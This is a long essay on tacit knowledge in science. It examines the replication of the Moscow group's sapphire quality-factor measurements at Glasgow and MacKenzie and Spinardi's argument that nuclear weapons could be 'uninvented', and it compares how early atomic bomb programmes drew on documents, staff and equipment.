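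Collins had found scientists negotiating over results they already had. In the Dutch projects, most of the negotiation came earlier, before anyone had a result to defend. In one original study, 98% of participants had behaved as predicted, and the team repeating it had to decide how low the figure could be before they counted the replication as a failure. One member proposed 75% and another 50%. The choice was still a social one, and they settled on 75% partly because reviewers might think 50% too lenient.

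Preregistration did not prevent every argument over whether a replication had succeeded. In a study across several laboratories, the results met the registered criteria in most laboratories but not all. Some of the team then decided that the criteria had been too strict and that the replication had succeeded, while another member insisted on keeping the criteria they had registered. The team agreed about the data but argued for a long time over how to describe it.

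Fixing the thresholds in advance would have protected Weber from the suspicion that he chose them to suit his results, but it would not have shown whether the IBM bar was sensitive enough. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they fail to find an effect. The Dutch researchers rarely concluded from a failed replication that the underlying theory was wrong. One of them, who studied an effect often seen in psychiatric patients, remained sure it was real and said, "It is just we cannot show it in the lab."

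## Measuring the quality of sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that its sapphire crystals rang for much longer than any Western laboratory could achieve. A Western group first got a comparable result in June 1999, after physicists from Moscow and Glasgow had worked in each other's laboratories. Collins watched some of the Glasgow experiments that summer and interviewed the people who did them.

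### Why a mirror should ring for a long time

According to *Thermoelastic-damping noise from sapphire mirrors*, the heavy mirrors of a laser interferometer vibrate slightly from their own heat, which sets a fundamental limit on the sensitivity of all such instruments. A mirror with little internal friction rings for a long time when struck, and most of its thermal vibration stays close to the frequencies at which it rings, typically tens of thousands of cycles a second. It therefore vibrates less between 10 and 1,000 cycles a second, the range that matters most for the LIGO detectors.

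In *Sapphire beamsplitters and test masses for advanced laser interferometer gravitational wave detectors*, Ju, Notcutt and colleagues (1996) calculated that a sapphire mirror would have less than a sixteenth of the thermal noise of a silica mirror of the same size. They relied on the Moscow group's figure for the quality of sapphire, which nobody in the West had yet managed to repeat.

That figure was a quality factor, or Q. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, give the usual formula:

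Q = πfτ

where f is the frequency and τ is the time the amplitude takes to fall to 1/e of its starting value, or about 37%. Energy varies as the square of amplitude, so the crystal loses a fraction 2/(fτ) of its energy in each cycle. Q is 2π divided by that fraction, which makes it a pure number.

The Moscow group reported Q values of up to 4×10⁸ at room temperature. For a crystal that rings at 40 kHz, the decay time τ is 4×10⁸/(π × 40,000), or about 3,180 seconds (53 minutes). The best Western value before 1999, about 5×10⁷, gives 6.6 minutes.

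In his published article, Collins instead explains Q as the number of seconds the ringing takes to fall to half its amplitude, and so says that ringing can last for tens of years. This is a mistake, and it doesn't fit his own description of the experiment, in which a good crystal took about 20 minutes to measure and a poor one about a minute. A 40 kHz crystal with a Q of 4×10⁸ would lose about 31% of its amplitude in 20 minutes, which is easily enough to measure. The mistake does not affect the rest of his account.

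### From the Moscow claims to June 1999

To measure Q, the experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder from a single loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamp the ends of the loop above it. They pump the air out of the chamber, set the crystal ringing with an alternating electric field, switch the field off and use a laser to follow the decay. Braginsky and Mitrofanov (2002), in *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire*, a talk by two members of the Moscow group, wrote the result as a sum of losses:

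1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(material) + 1/Q(surface) + 1/Q(support)

A bad suspension can therefore make a good crystal look poor. If the surface and support together waste seven times as much energy as the sapphire, a crystal with a Q of 4×10⁸ will appear to have a Q of only 5×10⁷. A low reading could come from a poor crystal or an unskilled experimenter, but a high reading was much harder to get by accident, because hardly anything could keep a crystal ringing at 40 kHz without the experimenters knowing. Collins notes that in this respect the measurement was more like building a laser than detecting telepathy, where information that leaks through the ordinary senses can produce a false success. A faulty instrument or a dishonest experimenter could still have produced a high reading.

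Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried and failed to reproduce the Moscow values, and some Western physicists began to doubt them. One told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". Others wondered whether the Moscow group had special crystals developed for military use, and the group apparently did nothing to deny this. Western physicists also knew too little about Russian science to judge which laboratories were good. In the Moscow group's favour, the result broke no known law of physics, and the group's leader, Vladimir Braginsky, was well known in the field and had the support of the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne.

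In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions for it without measuring a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they emailed him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

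Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over a week and measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with American sapphire, so the secret could not have been a special Russian crystal. By September, Collins had heard that a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the measurement at Stanford, again on American sapphire and with no Russian present. But this physicist had been in Glasgow during Checkhov's visits.

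These values were still well below the Moscow maximum. *Substrate mechanical loss studies* (Rowan, 2002) gave about 2.7×10⁸ for recent measurements, compared with more than 4×10⁸ for the original ones. The recent values were enough for the planned Advanced LIGO detectors, which required 2×10⁸. But Braginsky and two colleagues had meanwhile shown that sapphire has another kind of thermal noise, caused by the material expanding and contracting as its temperature fluctuates. This is why room-temperature detectors do not use sapphire mirrors, according to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016), although the cooled Japanese detector KAGRA does.

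### What the Glasgow group learned by watching

A ringing crystal loses energy quickly if the thread that holds it resonates at the same frequency. The Glasgow group had been using suspensions about as long as those in a full-scale detector. Checkhov made his as short as possible, because the resonant frequencies of a short thread are further apart and less likely to match the crystal's. The Moscow group's 1985 book, *Systems with Small Dissipation*, has a drawing of a very short suspension, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic.

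Checkhov also saved time on the vacuum. The Glasgow group had been pumping for about two and a half hours before every run. He pumped for half as long before trial runs and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement, because most of what he could learn from the trial runs did not depend on it. Collins classifies both the short suspension and the poorer vacuum as concealed knowledge, mismatched salience or a mixture of the two.

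The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point where the thread entered, without cutting it. The Glasgow group could have read that clamping was important, but they only saw how much care it took when they watched Checkhov work. They had been hanging their crystals from steel piano wire, and he gave them fine Chinese silk. The Moscow group had found by trial and error that other silks gave a lower Q. Tungsten wire could double it, but the wire needed polishing to just the right degree and was harder to clamp, so they saved it for the final measurement.

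Grease stopped the thread from sticking and slipping against the crystal. The 1985 book recommends a fatty film and gives pork fat as an example, but the Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease called Apiezon. After watching Checkhov, they switched to lard. They greased a thick thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it to leave a thin ring of fat on the crystal, then rehung the crystal on fine silk in the same place. Checkhov sometimes greased the silk just by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this too, found that some of them had skin too dry for it, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

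Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick. One physicist told Collins that he could more or less judge the amount of grease by looking at the ring of fat, and that there had probably been too little in a run that had just given a slightly low Q. But he already knew the result of that run, so this is weak evidence that he could judge the amount by eye.

Collins spreads the clamp, thread and grease across mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. He admits that the sorting is untidy.

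The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, thought the most important thing they had learned was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it as the true value. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed such a figure. Patience fits best under mismatched salience, though Collins does not assign it to any of his five kinds. The Glasgow group saw agreement between runs as a sign that the work was finished, whereas Checkhov knew that a poor suspension could repeatedly give the same low figure.

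Much of this was easy to write down. Braginsky and Mitrofanov fitted the main points onto one slide: a loop of silk or polished metal, a length at which the wire does not resonate with the crystal, and a layer of grease. The slide leaves out how much grease to use and how carefully to set the clamp.

### Trust, and knowing that it can be done

The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, though they had not seen a high Q there. They kept believing through months of failure, even when Checkhov told them he had given them the wrong crystal. Collins remarks that in a test of the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. He concludes that successful replication creates trust but often requires some trust first. Western laboratories kept trying because they already had some confidence in the Moscow group, and the Glasgow group tried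 harder after the visits increased their confidence.

Donald's reasons were partly personal, but the group could also check Checkhov's warnings. When he said a change to the apparatus would make the result worse, it did. This was good evidence that he understood suspensions, though not that sapphire could reach 10⁸. Donald was also speaking after the group had succeeded, when it was easy to remember Checkhov as always right. A more suspicious group might have asked about the crystal before hanging it 20 different ways. If the Moscow figures had been wrong, trust would have kept the Glasgow group looking for something that did not exist.

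Trust also gave the group confidence that a high Q was possible. A physicist who had regularly built helium–neon lasers told Collins that they took so much patience to align that people wouldn't believe the lasers could work unless they already knew that they did. The inventor did not have this knowledge. It is explicit, and although it doesn't tell a copier how to build the device, it gives them a reason to keep trying after a failure.

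### Reporting how hard it was

Collins proposes that scientists publish a second-order measure of skill along with their results, to tell readers how difficult the work was. He had argued for this in 1996 with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. In his sample wording, the experimenters report that their first success took about 17 months and 165 runs of around a day each. They add that a new sample now usually takes about seven two-hour runs, though it can take from one to 13, and they include a chart of the last ten samples.

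He argues that people need to know how long to persevere. Someone who thought cycling took a minute to learn would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that nobody could ride a bicycle. People could also use such a measure to decide when to stop. If the Glasgow group had known that experienced people never needed more than 13 runs, they might have suspected the crystal before trying their twentieth suspension, even allowing for their own inexperience.

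The information would take up only a few lines. Collins thinks the main obstacle is that scientists usually write as if their work had been effortless, so authors who admitted to 165 runs would look weak. He offers no evidence that papers containing such a measure are easier to replicate.

### Replication without a visit

Collins mentions in one sentence that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. If the group did this without help from Moscow, personal contact was useful but not essential.

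The fullest Australian evidence is in *Properties of a Monolithic Sapphire Parametric Transducer* (Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, 2002), from the University of Western Australia, which reports a Q of 1.5×10⁸ at room temperature. This may not be the experiment Collins had in mind, since the team got their best results with niobium wire and only 6×10⁷ with tungsten. They took a formula from the Moscow group's book that predicts how energy loss rises and falls with wire length, then tested four lengths. An ungreased crystal reached 1.0×10⁸ on a 37.5 mm wire, but only 2.9×10⁷ when the wire was half a millimetre longer. Grease improved the Q at all four lengths, by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5.

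Ju and colleagues had been "pessimistic" about hanging mirrors from silk or tungsten and preferred a thin metal membrane. Locke and colleagues, at the same university, corrected this view when they compared a wire loop with a niobium spring suspension and measured a quality factor of only 5×10⁶ with the spring.

Locke and colleagues mention no visit to or from Moscow, so they apparently got from a book and systematic testing much of what the Glasgow group got from Checkhov. This is only moderately strong evidence, because papers seldom mention visits and physicists in this field met often. The formula did not remove the need for trial and error. Bourhill and colleagues, working later at the same university, say that it agrees with experiment only qualitatively, and they had to hang the crystal on a new wire for each length they tried.

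The Australian results also count against a popular version of the story. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 *Nature* editorial, presents the grease as the solution to the mystery, and says Western researchers found it only after years of struggling with lubricants. It defines tacit knowledge as know-how that people can pass on only through direct contact. But lard worked as well as skin grease, the Moscow book had already recommended fat, and Bourhill and colleagues measured a quality factor of 8×10⁷ at 127 kHz without any grease.

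By 2003 the method needed little explanation. *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting* (Willems and Busby, 2003) describes in one sentence how two 40 kg sapphires were hung at Caltech from polished metal wires greased with lard. Both crystals reached a quality factor of at least 2×10⁸, and the type of wire made no systematic difference. The Caltech physicists may still have learned some of the method in person, since they belonged to the same collaboration as the Moscow and Glasgow groups.

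## Nuclear weapons designers and their computer codes

By the 1980s, American nuclear weapons designers had put far more of their knowledge into software than the builders of lasers ever put on paper, so they should have been the group best able to work from explicit knowledge alone. Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty people, almost all from the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. The interviewers neither asked for nor received secret information, so the interviews cover how designers worked but not the features of particular weapons.

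### What the codes left out

Designers call their programs "codes". A typical American code of the time had between 100,000 and 1,000,000 lines, and designers had many to choose from. They also had first use of the world's fastest computers. Some laboratory staff felt that design had become routine, even dull.

Most of the physics in the codes was well established, but it was hard to work out what it implied for a particular weapon, in which many processes affect one another within a very short time. One designer said that people couldn't write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them, and that the most modern codes still left out major pieces of physics. By one estimate in the interviews, a code accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a fusion one, and the designers found the fission stage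 harder to predict.

Designers could not derive some of the numbers a code needed from theory, so they estimated them from measurements made during explosive tests. They then compared the code's predictions with the results and adjusted the code to fit. Nobody used a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Even then, its predictions almost never matched the next test exactly. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the yield, the energy of the explosion, came within 25% of it.

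A code that matched past test results could still be wrong. Instruments inside a bomb would have stopped it from working, and the explosion almost immediately destroyed any nearby. Most of the data therefore showed only the combined effect of everything that had happened, which several different models could reproduce. One designer explained that a model might look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and that nobody knew in which circumstances it would fail. Some codes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. Between 10% and 30% of American tests were meant to investigate the physics rather than try out a weapon, but they had the same limits. Agreement with past tests was therefore good evidence about similar weapons but much weaker evidence about a new kind.

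### Judgment, and who had it

Designers called what they added to the codes "judgment". They meant a feel for what would work, and in particular for which parts of a code to trust. A code would calculate a yield for almost any design, and the designer had to decide whether the design was similar enough to tested ones for the figure to be reliable. Designers also used judgment to choose approximations when writing a code, and to estimate how much age, temperature or small variations in manufacture would reduce a weapon's performance.

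One designer tried to write all this down in a classified textbook and gave up. "It's too dynamic," he told MacKenzie and Spinardi. They take this as a sign that some of the knowledge perhaps could not be codified. But this was a single attempt, and "dynamic" may only mean that the knowledge changed faster than one person could write it down, in which case a larger team might have kept up.

New designers learned slowly, and there were few good ones. Even someone with a background in the right areas of physics took five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. The two presumably had different ideas of who was good.

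Younger designers learned by working alongside senior ones. They showed their simulation results and their interpretations of experiments to colleagues with experience of nuclear tests, who confirmed or corrected them. No design went into production without extensive review of this kind, so a weapon never depended on one person's judgment. The reviews could be brutal. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their proposals.

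Gusterson did his fieldwork at Livermore, and in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he compared nuclear tests to rituals that turned newcomers into full members of the community and gave designers a sense of mastery over the weapons. On this account, a test ban would deprive designers of their way of training and ranking one another, as well as a source of data. The account is also a reason to be cautious about what designers told interviewers, since people who owe their standing to tests may sincerely overestimate how much of their knowledge depends on testing.

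MacKenzie and Spinardi's warning that some of the testimony belonged to a campaign against a test ban applies here too. They also thought the evidence was limited by the kind of weapon the interviewees had worked on. The armed services wanted warheads that were small and light for their power, which pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change in conditions could greatly reduce the yield. Everyone agreed that such designs needed experienced judgment. Larger and simpler weapons are more forgiving, so the interviews are much weaker evidence about them. The history of how other countries got the bomb is better evidence there.

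### The uninvention argument

Many defence scholars have held that nobody can undo the discovery of nuclear weapons, any more than the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this is true only if explicit knowledge is enough to make them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Designing and producing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People gain this tacit knowledge by designing, making and testing weapons, and from others who have done so.
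3. Skills decay without practice, and they die out if nobody trains a new generation.
4. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge could vanish even though the documents survived.
5. People who wanted the weapons back could not then simply copy them from the surviving drawings, instructions and specimens. They would have to recreate the missing knowledge, and this would not necessarily be easier than it was the first time.

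In that sense, a long enough halt would uninvent nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them.

The interviews support the first two premises, at least for modern warheads. The third rests on common experience. The fourth premise's figure of two generations is a guess, since no country has stopped for that long and then started again.

The fifth premise needs the most qualification, and MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate it. Later designers, unlike the first, would know that nuclear weapons were possible. They could draw on skills that had survived in other industries, such as nuclear power and conventional explosives. They might also settle for a crude weapon, which could take much less skill to develop than those in the arsenals of the existing nuclear powers.

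The codes would also help anyone who obtained a copy. Designers had adjusted each code to fit the results of nuclear tests, so the files contained some of what they had learned. But people with only a copy would not know how far to trust it for a weapon unlike those already tested, even if they had a faster computer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claimed only that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction, slowing a weapons program without stopping it. After a long halt, a country would need much time and effort to rebuild its arsenal, even with detailed records, and inspectors or intelligence agencies might find out before it finished. MacKenzie and Spinardi added that this obstacle would be effective only if uranium and plutonium were also controlled and governments came to see their interests differently.

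### The moratorium of 1958

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a country might accidentally uninvent its nuclear weapons by keeping them but no longer testing them. The three-year pause in US testing that began in 1958 was a small precedent. Older interviewees remembered that designers came to rely on the codes more and believe them more, especially once some of the senior staff had left. As one put it, "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left."

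This confidence collapsed after the moratorium ended, when doubts arose about how the codes treated the ageing of one component. The laboratories set off an underground explosion, which showed that the codes had severely underestimated the effect of ageing. Many weapons in the arsenal were suddenly suspect.

These are recollections, some thirty years old, from people who mostly wanted testing to continue. But the underground test gave a definite result that contradicted the codes. It also shows that confidence can rise while nobody can check it. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood that particular problem, and that the weapons of the time had been more forgiving than modern ones.

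In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired members to discuss its future. Several worried about what would happen to designers' judgment. One of them expected that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. The same speaker suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The record shows no disagreement. The suggestion could have been a sincere view of how much the work depended on testing, or a way to make a test ban look damaging.

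A test ban would also change how designers settled arguments. While they could test, they might dispute why a weapon had failed but seldom whether it had, as with a TEA laser. Without tests, they would have to judge a weapon by the codes, and the codes by old tests of other weapons. That would put them closer to the position of the physicists who argued over Weber's bars.

### Sims's reply

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, answered the uninvention argument in 2007. He pointed out that designers were only one of many groups of specialists whose knowledge went into a weapon. These groups also needed to know how to work with one another, and Sims called this transactional knowledge. For example, an engineer has to know which changes to a part a designer will want to hear about, and the designer has to know what a factory can make.

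MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how weapons designers judged damage to parts. Parts inevitably picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture. Most did no harm, but a few could affect performance, and throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much. So the production plants reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. The arrangement worked only if plant workers could recognise what was worth reporting and designers could judge a part from someone else's description.

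Workers at the production plants also had unwritten knowledge. "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," according to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, and the workers learned how to supply the missing details. For one metal-bonding process, no instrument could match the human eye in judging when a surface was clean enough.

Sims's point makes uninvention through retirement look harder. If fifty designers retired, they would not take everything with them, because much of the knowledge was never theirs. But uninvention through disruption looks easier, because transactional knowledge belongs to people who deal with one another regularly. An organisation could lose it through a reorganisation or a plant closure while every specialist was still at work. At Los Alamos, the cycle of designing, building and testing had repeatedly brought the different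 specialists together and trained newcomers. When the tests ended, the laboratories needed other joint work for the same purposes.

Sims also argued that working without testing created new knowledge as well as losing old knowledge. The American programme that replaced testing, Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, was meant to keep the existing arsenal working indefinitely. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, describes its scientists as "gerontologists" who study how weapons age, and considers this far more challenging than designing new ones. During the Cold War the laboratories needed such knowledge less, because they planned to replace each type of weapon before it grew old. One defender of the programme said the laboratories knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify old ones. He was answering critics who suspected the laboratories wanted new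 facilities for other reasons, so he had a motive for stressing the difficulty. Even so, certifying old weapons was a new problem, and people had to learn how to solve it.

This is a good objection to the idea that knowledge is simply lost after the last test, but a weaker one to the narrower worry about judgment. Someone can learn a great deal about how a material ages and still misjudge whether the change will matter in an explosion. The mistake that came to light after the 1958 moratorium was of this kind.

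Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the broader view of the technology to deliberate disarmament. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, which a country would have to "unmake". This process includes the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with new forms of governance and a change in how people talk about the weapons. Ritchie writes of making disarmament as irreversible as possible, which treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. That fits the evidence better than a sharp line between weapons that exist and weapons that have been uninvented. His view also implies that a government could not rely on forgetting alone, because institutions that still valued the weapons would keep training people to make them.

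### More than thirty years without a test

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Testing stopped because of a moratorium imposed by law, not because designers had decided that their codes were good enough. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* recounts how the moratorium's sponsor attached it to a bill that funded a particle accelerator in Texas, a state President Bush hoped to carry in that year's election. The law allowed up to fifteen more tests to prepare the arsenal for a permanent ban. Hazel O'Leary, the next administration's energy secretary, feared that these would lead back to regular testing. In May 1993 she called the laboratory directors and their advisers to Washington to make the case for the tests, which never took place.

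The moratorium came into question again on 29 October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others missile tests, and later statements from the administration did not clear this up.

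Nearly a year later, Russia still described the moratorium as in force and threatened by the order, according to *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (Zakharova, 2026), published by the state outlet Vesti. An explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs the American weapons programme, said the explosion was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

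Outside experts mostly opposed a return to full testing. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* that they think other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge by doing so. This assumes that the United States is still ahead, so these experts evidently don't think three decades without tests have ruined its expertise. It also assumes that explosive tests can teach a country things it would struggle to learn otherwise, as the designers had told MacKenzie and Spinardi.

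In the mid-1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it far from clear that the major nuclear powers would order new types of weapon in the foreseeable future, and they thought the laboratories might become custodians of old ones. That expectation has not held up well. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page now lists development and modernisation as well as stewardship among its tasks, and the NNSA is trying to speed up production of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the NNSA of cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that, according to elite scientists, doesn't exist.

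Making pits again gives people practice and so works against uninvention. It also requires the kind of judgment that worried the designers. A new part is never quite identical to the one in the tested weapon, because materials, suppliers and workers change, and somebody has to decide whether the differences matter. The weapons complex has already had trouble remaking at least one old material, Fogbank.

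The American record therefore can't confirm or refute the full uninvention argument, which is about a halt in design and production lasting perhaps two generations. The United States has stopped only nuclear explosions, and for little more than one generation. The record is more relevant to the fear that judgment formed by testing would die out. A designer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026, so most people with that experience must have retired or be close to it. Their successors have better computers, many more years of data on ageing and the results of all the old tests. They can also catch some of their mistakes with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, but after the 1958 moratorium only a nuclear explosion showed how wrong the codes had been.

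## How the ability to build atomic bombs spread

MacKenzie and Spinardi used historical evidence to find out whether tacit knowledge also mattered for a country's first bomb, which could be simpler than the warheads their interviewees designed. They looked at how much work the first designers still had to do once they understood the physics, and at how well later programmes did with the documents, staff or equipment they could get.

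### From idea to device at Los Alamos

Some physicists expected the work at the Los Alamos laboratory to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because making a bomb would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. In April 1943 Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that already covered the principle of the bomb and much of the relevant physics.

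The first plans for the laboratory, drawn up in autumn 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, enlarged the plans only slightly. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Some of this growth had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on the purification of plutonium, which the original plans had placed elsewhere. There was also a gap in explicit knowledge. Plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples that physicists had studied before, so in 1944 the laboratory had to abandon one of its designs.

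But much of the work was engineering that the physicists had underestimated. They had expected to buy one major component from the military, for example, but ended up doing most of its design and testing themselves. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. When the work moved into fluid dynamics, the physicists' approach was too formal and mathematical, and most of their intuitive understanding reportedly came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

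The founders of Los Alamos had imagined something like a large university physics department. By 1945 the laboratory was a complex organisation in which most new recruits did narrow tasks, so no single person could have taken its knowledge elsewhere.

### Livermore's early failures

In September 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Staff with the right clearances could read Los Alamos's documents, and the laboratory's fissile material came from the national stock. But few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the laboratory was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, including some twenty physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. The two laboratories were on bad terms, which made it harder for the newcomers to learn from Los Alamos staff in person.

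Livermore tested its first two bombs in March and April 1953, and both fizzled. The first failed to destroy the tower that held it, and photographers from Los Alamos took pictures of the tower before Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a Jeep. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had its first success only in March 1955.

Dennis takes Livermore's failure as an example of competent people who had the documents but lacked the tacit knowledge. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying a different material, with which an experienced team might also have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test, although they had much less access to Los Alamos's work. Livermore's failure is better evidence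 that having a full set of papers on one kind of bomb does not make people good judges of another.

### Two attempts to copy the same bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki. Both got much of their information from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British mission.

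According to a 1995 newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Nobody in the Soviet programme had worked on the American one. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, already had a team developing its own bomb, but he and a few trusted colleagues decided that a copy would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

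Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". But he had reason to play down his debt to a spy, and people working from stolen papers would have repeated some experiments to check the papers. The production problems are better evidence of missing know-how. The scientists knew so little about manufacturing that in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, had to take charge of it. The documents still saved the team some effort by letting it pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The team's bomb was very close to the American one, with what the participants called minor differences.

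The British had people as well as information, because more than twenty members of their mission had worked in various parts of Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, so when Britain began its own programme in 1947, veterans of the mission helped to write a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful, because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had secretly kept some papers.

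The veterans could list the components and explain the principle, but they were much less sure how to make everything. None of them had worked on every aspect of the bomb, and they had only a sketchy knowledge of how to work plutonium. They also lacked some explicit knowledge. The numerical results were still in New Mexico, so they had to repeat experiments. In 1944 planners had expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

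The British bomb worked in October 1952, but it was not an exact copy of the American one. The Americans had assembled theirs on the ground. The British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon, so they changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi count the case as evidence that copying is difficult, but the British departed from the original because they took a different view of safety, not because they were unable to reproduce it.

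Britain, which had experienced people, took five years to build an atomic bomb, while the Soviet Union took four with only documents. This does not mean the people were useless, because Stalin gave the Soviet bomb enormous priority, whereas the British project had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff.

### Designs and equipment from abroad

France and China apparently developed their own designs. A few French scientists had taken part in the American project, but only in producing fissile material. The Soviets promised China a prototype bomb but broke the promise. Two Soviet weapons designers did come to China, but their hosts remembered them as being like "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the two left in 1960, they shredded their papers so badly that the Chinese could recover useful data. France and China both struggled mainly with practical engineering.

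Pakistan may be a stronger case. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, yet the Pakistanis took several years to master it. One official said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, a shortage of material cannot explain why Pakistan's first bomb took so long. But this evidence comes from news reports and unnamed officials, and nobody outside Pakistan knows exactly what its engineers found difficult.

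Iraq's programme was a test of whether money and equipment could make up for missing skills. It began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce and good computers. The Iraqis searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant software. Export controls stopped some purchases, but Western companies sold Iraq much of the specialised equipment it wanted. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors examined the programme in unusual detail and found at least five successive designs, each better than the last but none practical. One inspector suggested that a bomb built to the latest design could go off if it fell off a desk.

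Iraq had too few people with the skills to use the equipment, but it also had very little fissile material. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, which left Iraq with the harder task of enriching uranium. For this it used a type of machine that the Americans had used during the Second World War. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq partly because they expected it to build on other countries' progress rather than repeat the work of the Manhattan Project.

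### Missing know-how or missing material?

The table compares the main programmes, mostly from MacKenzie and Spinardi's account.

| Programme | Began | First successful test | Information from earlier programmes | Staff from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1942 | 1945 | None | None |
| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | Los Alamos's files | A small minority |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description from a spy | None |
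| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Manual written from memory | Veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No sign of a copied design | None in weapons design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Fragments | None |
| Iraq | Mid-1970s | None by 1991 | Open literature and software | Few, if any |

Every country that came later took longer than the United States, but this alone proves little, because none of them could spend as freely. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors reached 45,000, far more than ever worked on the bomb itself. All the programmes in the table except Livermore also had to produce their own fissile material.

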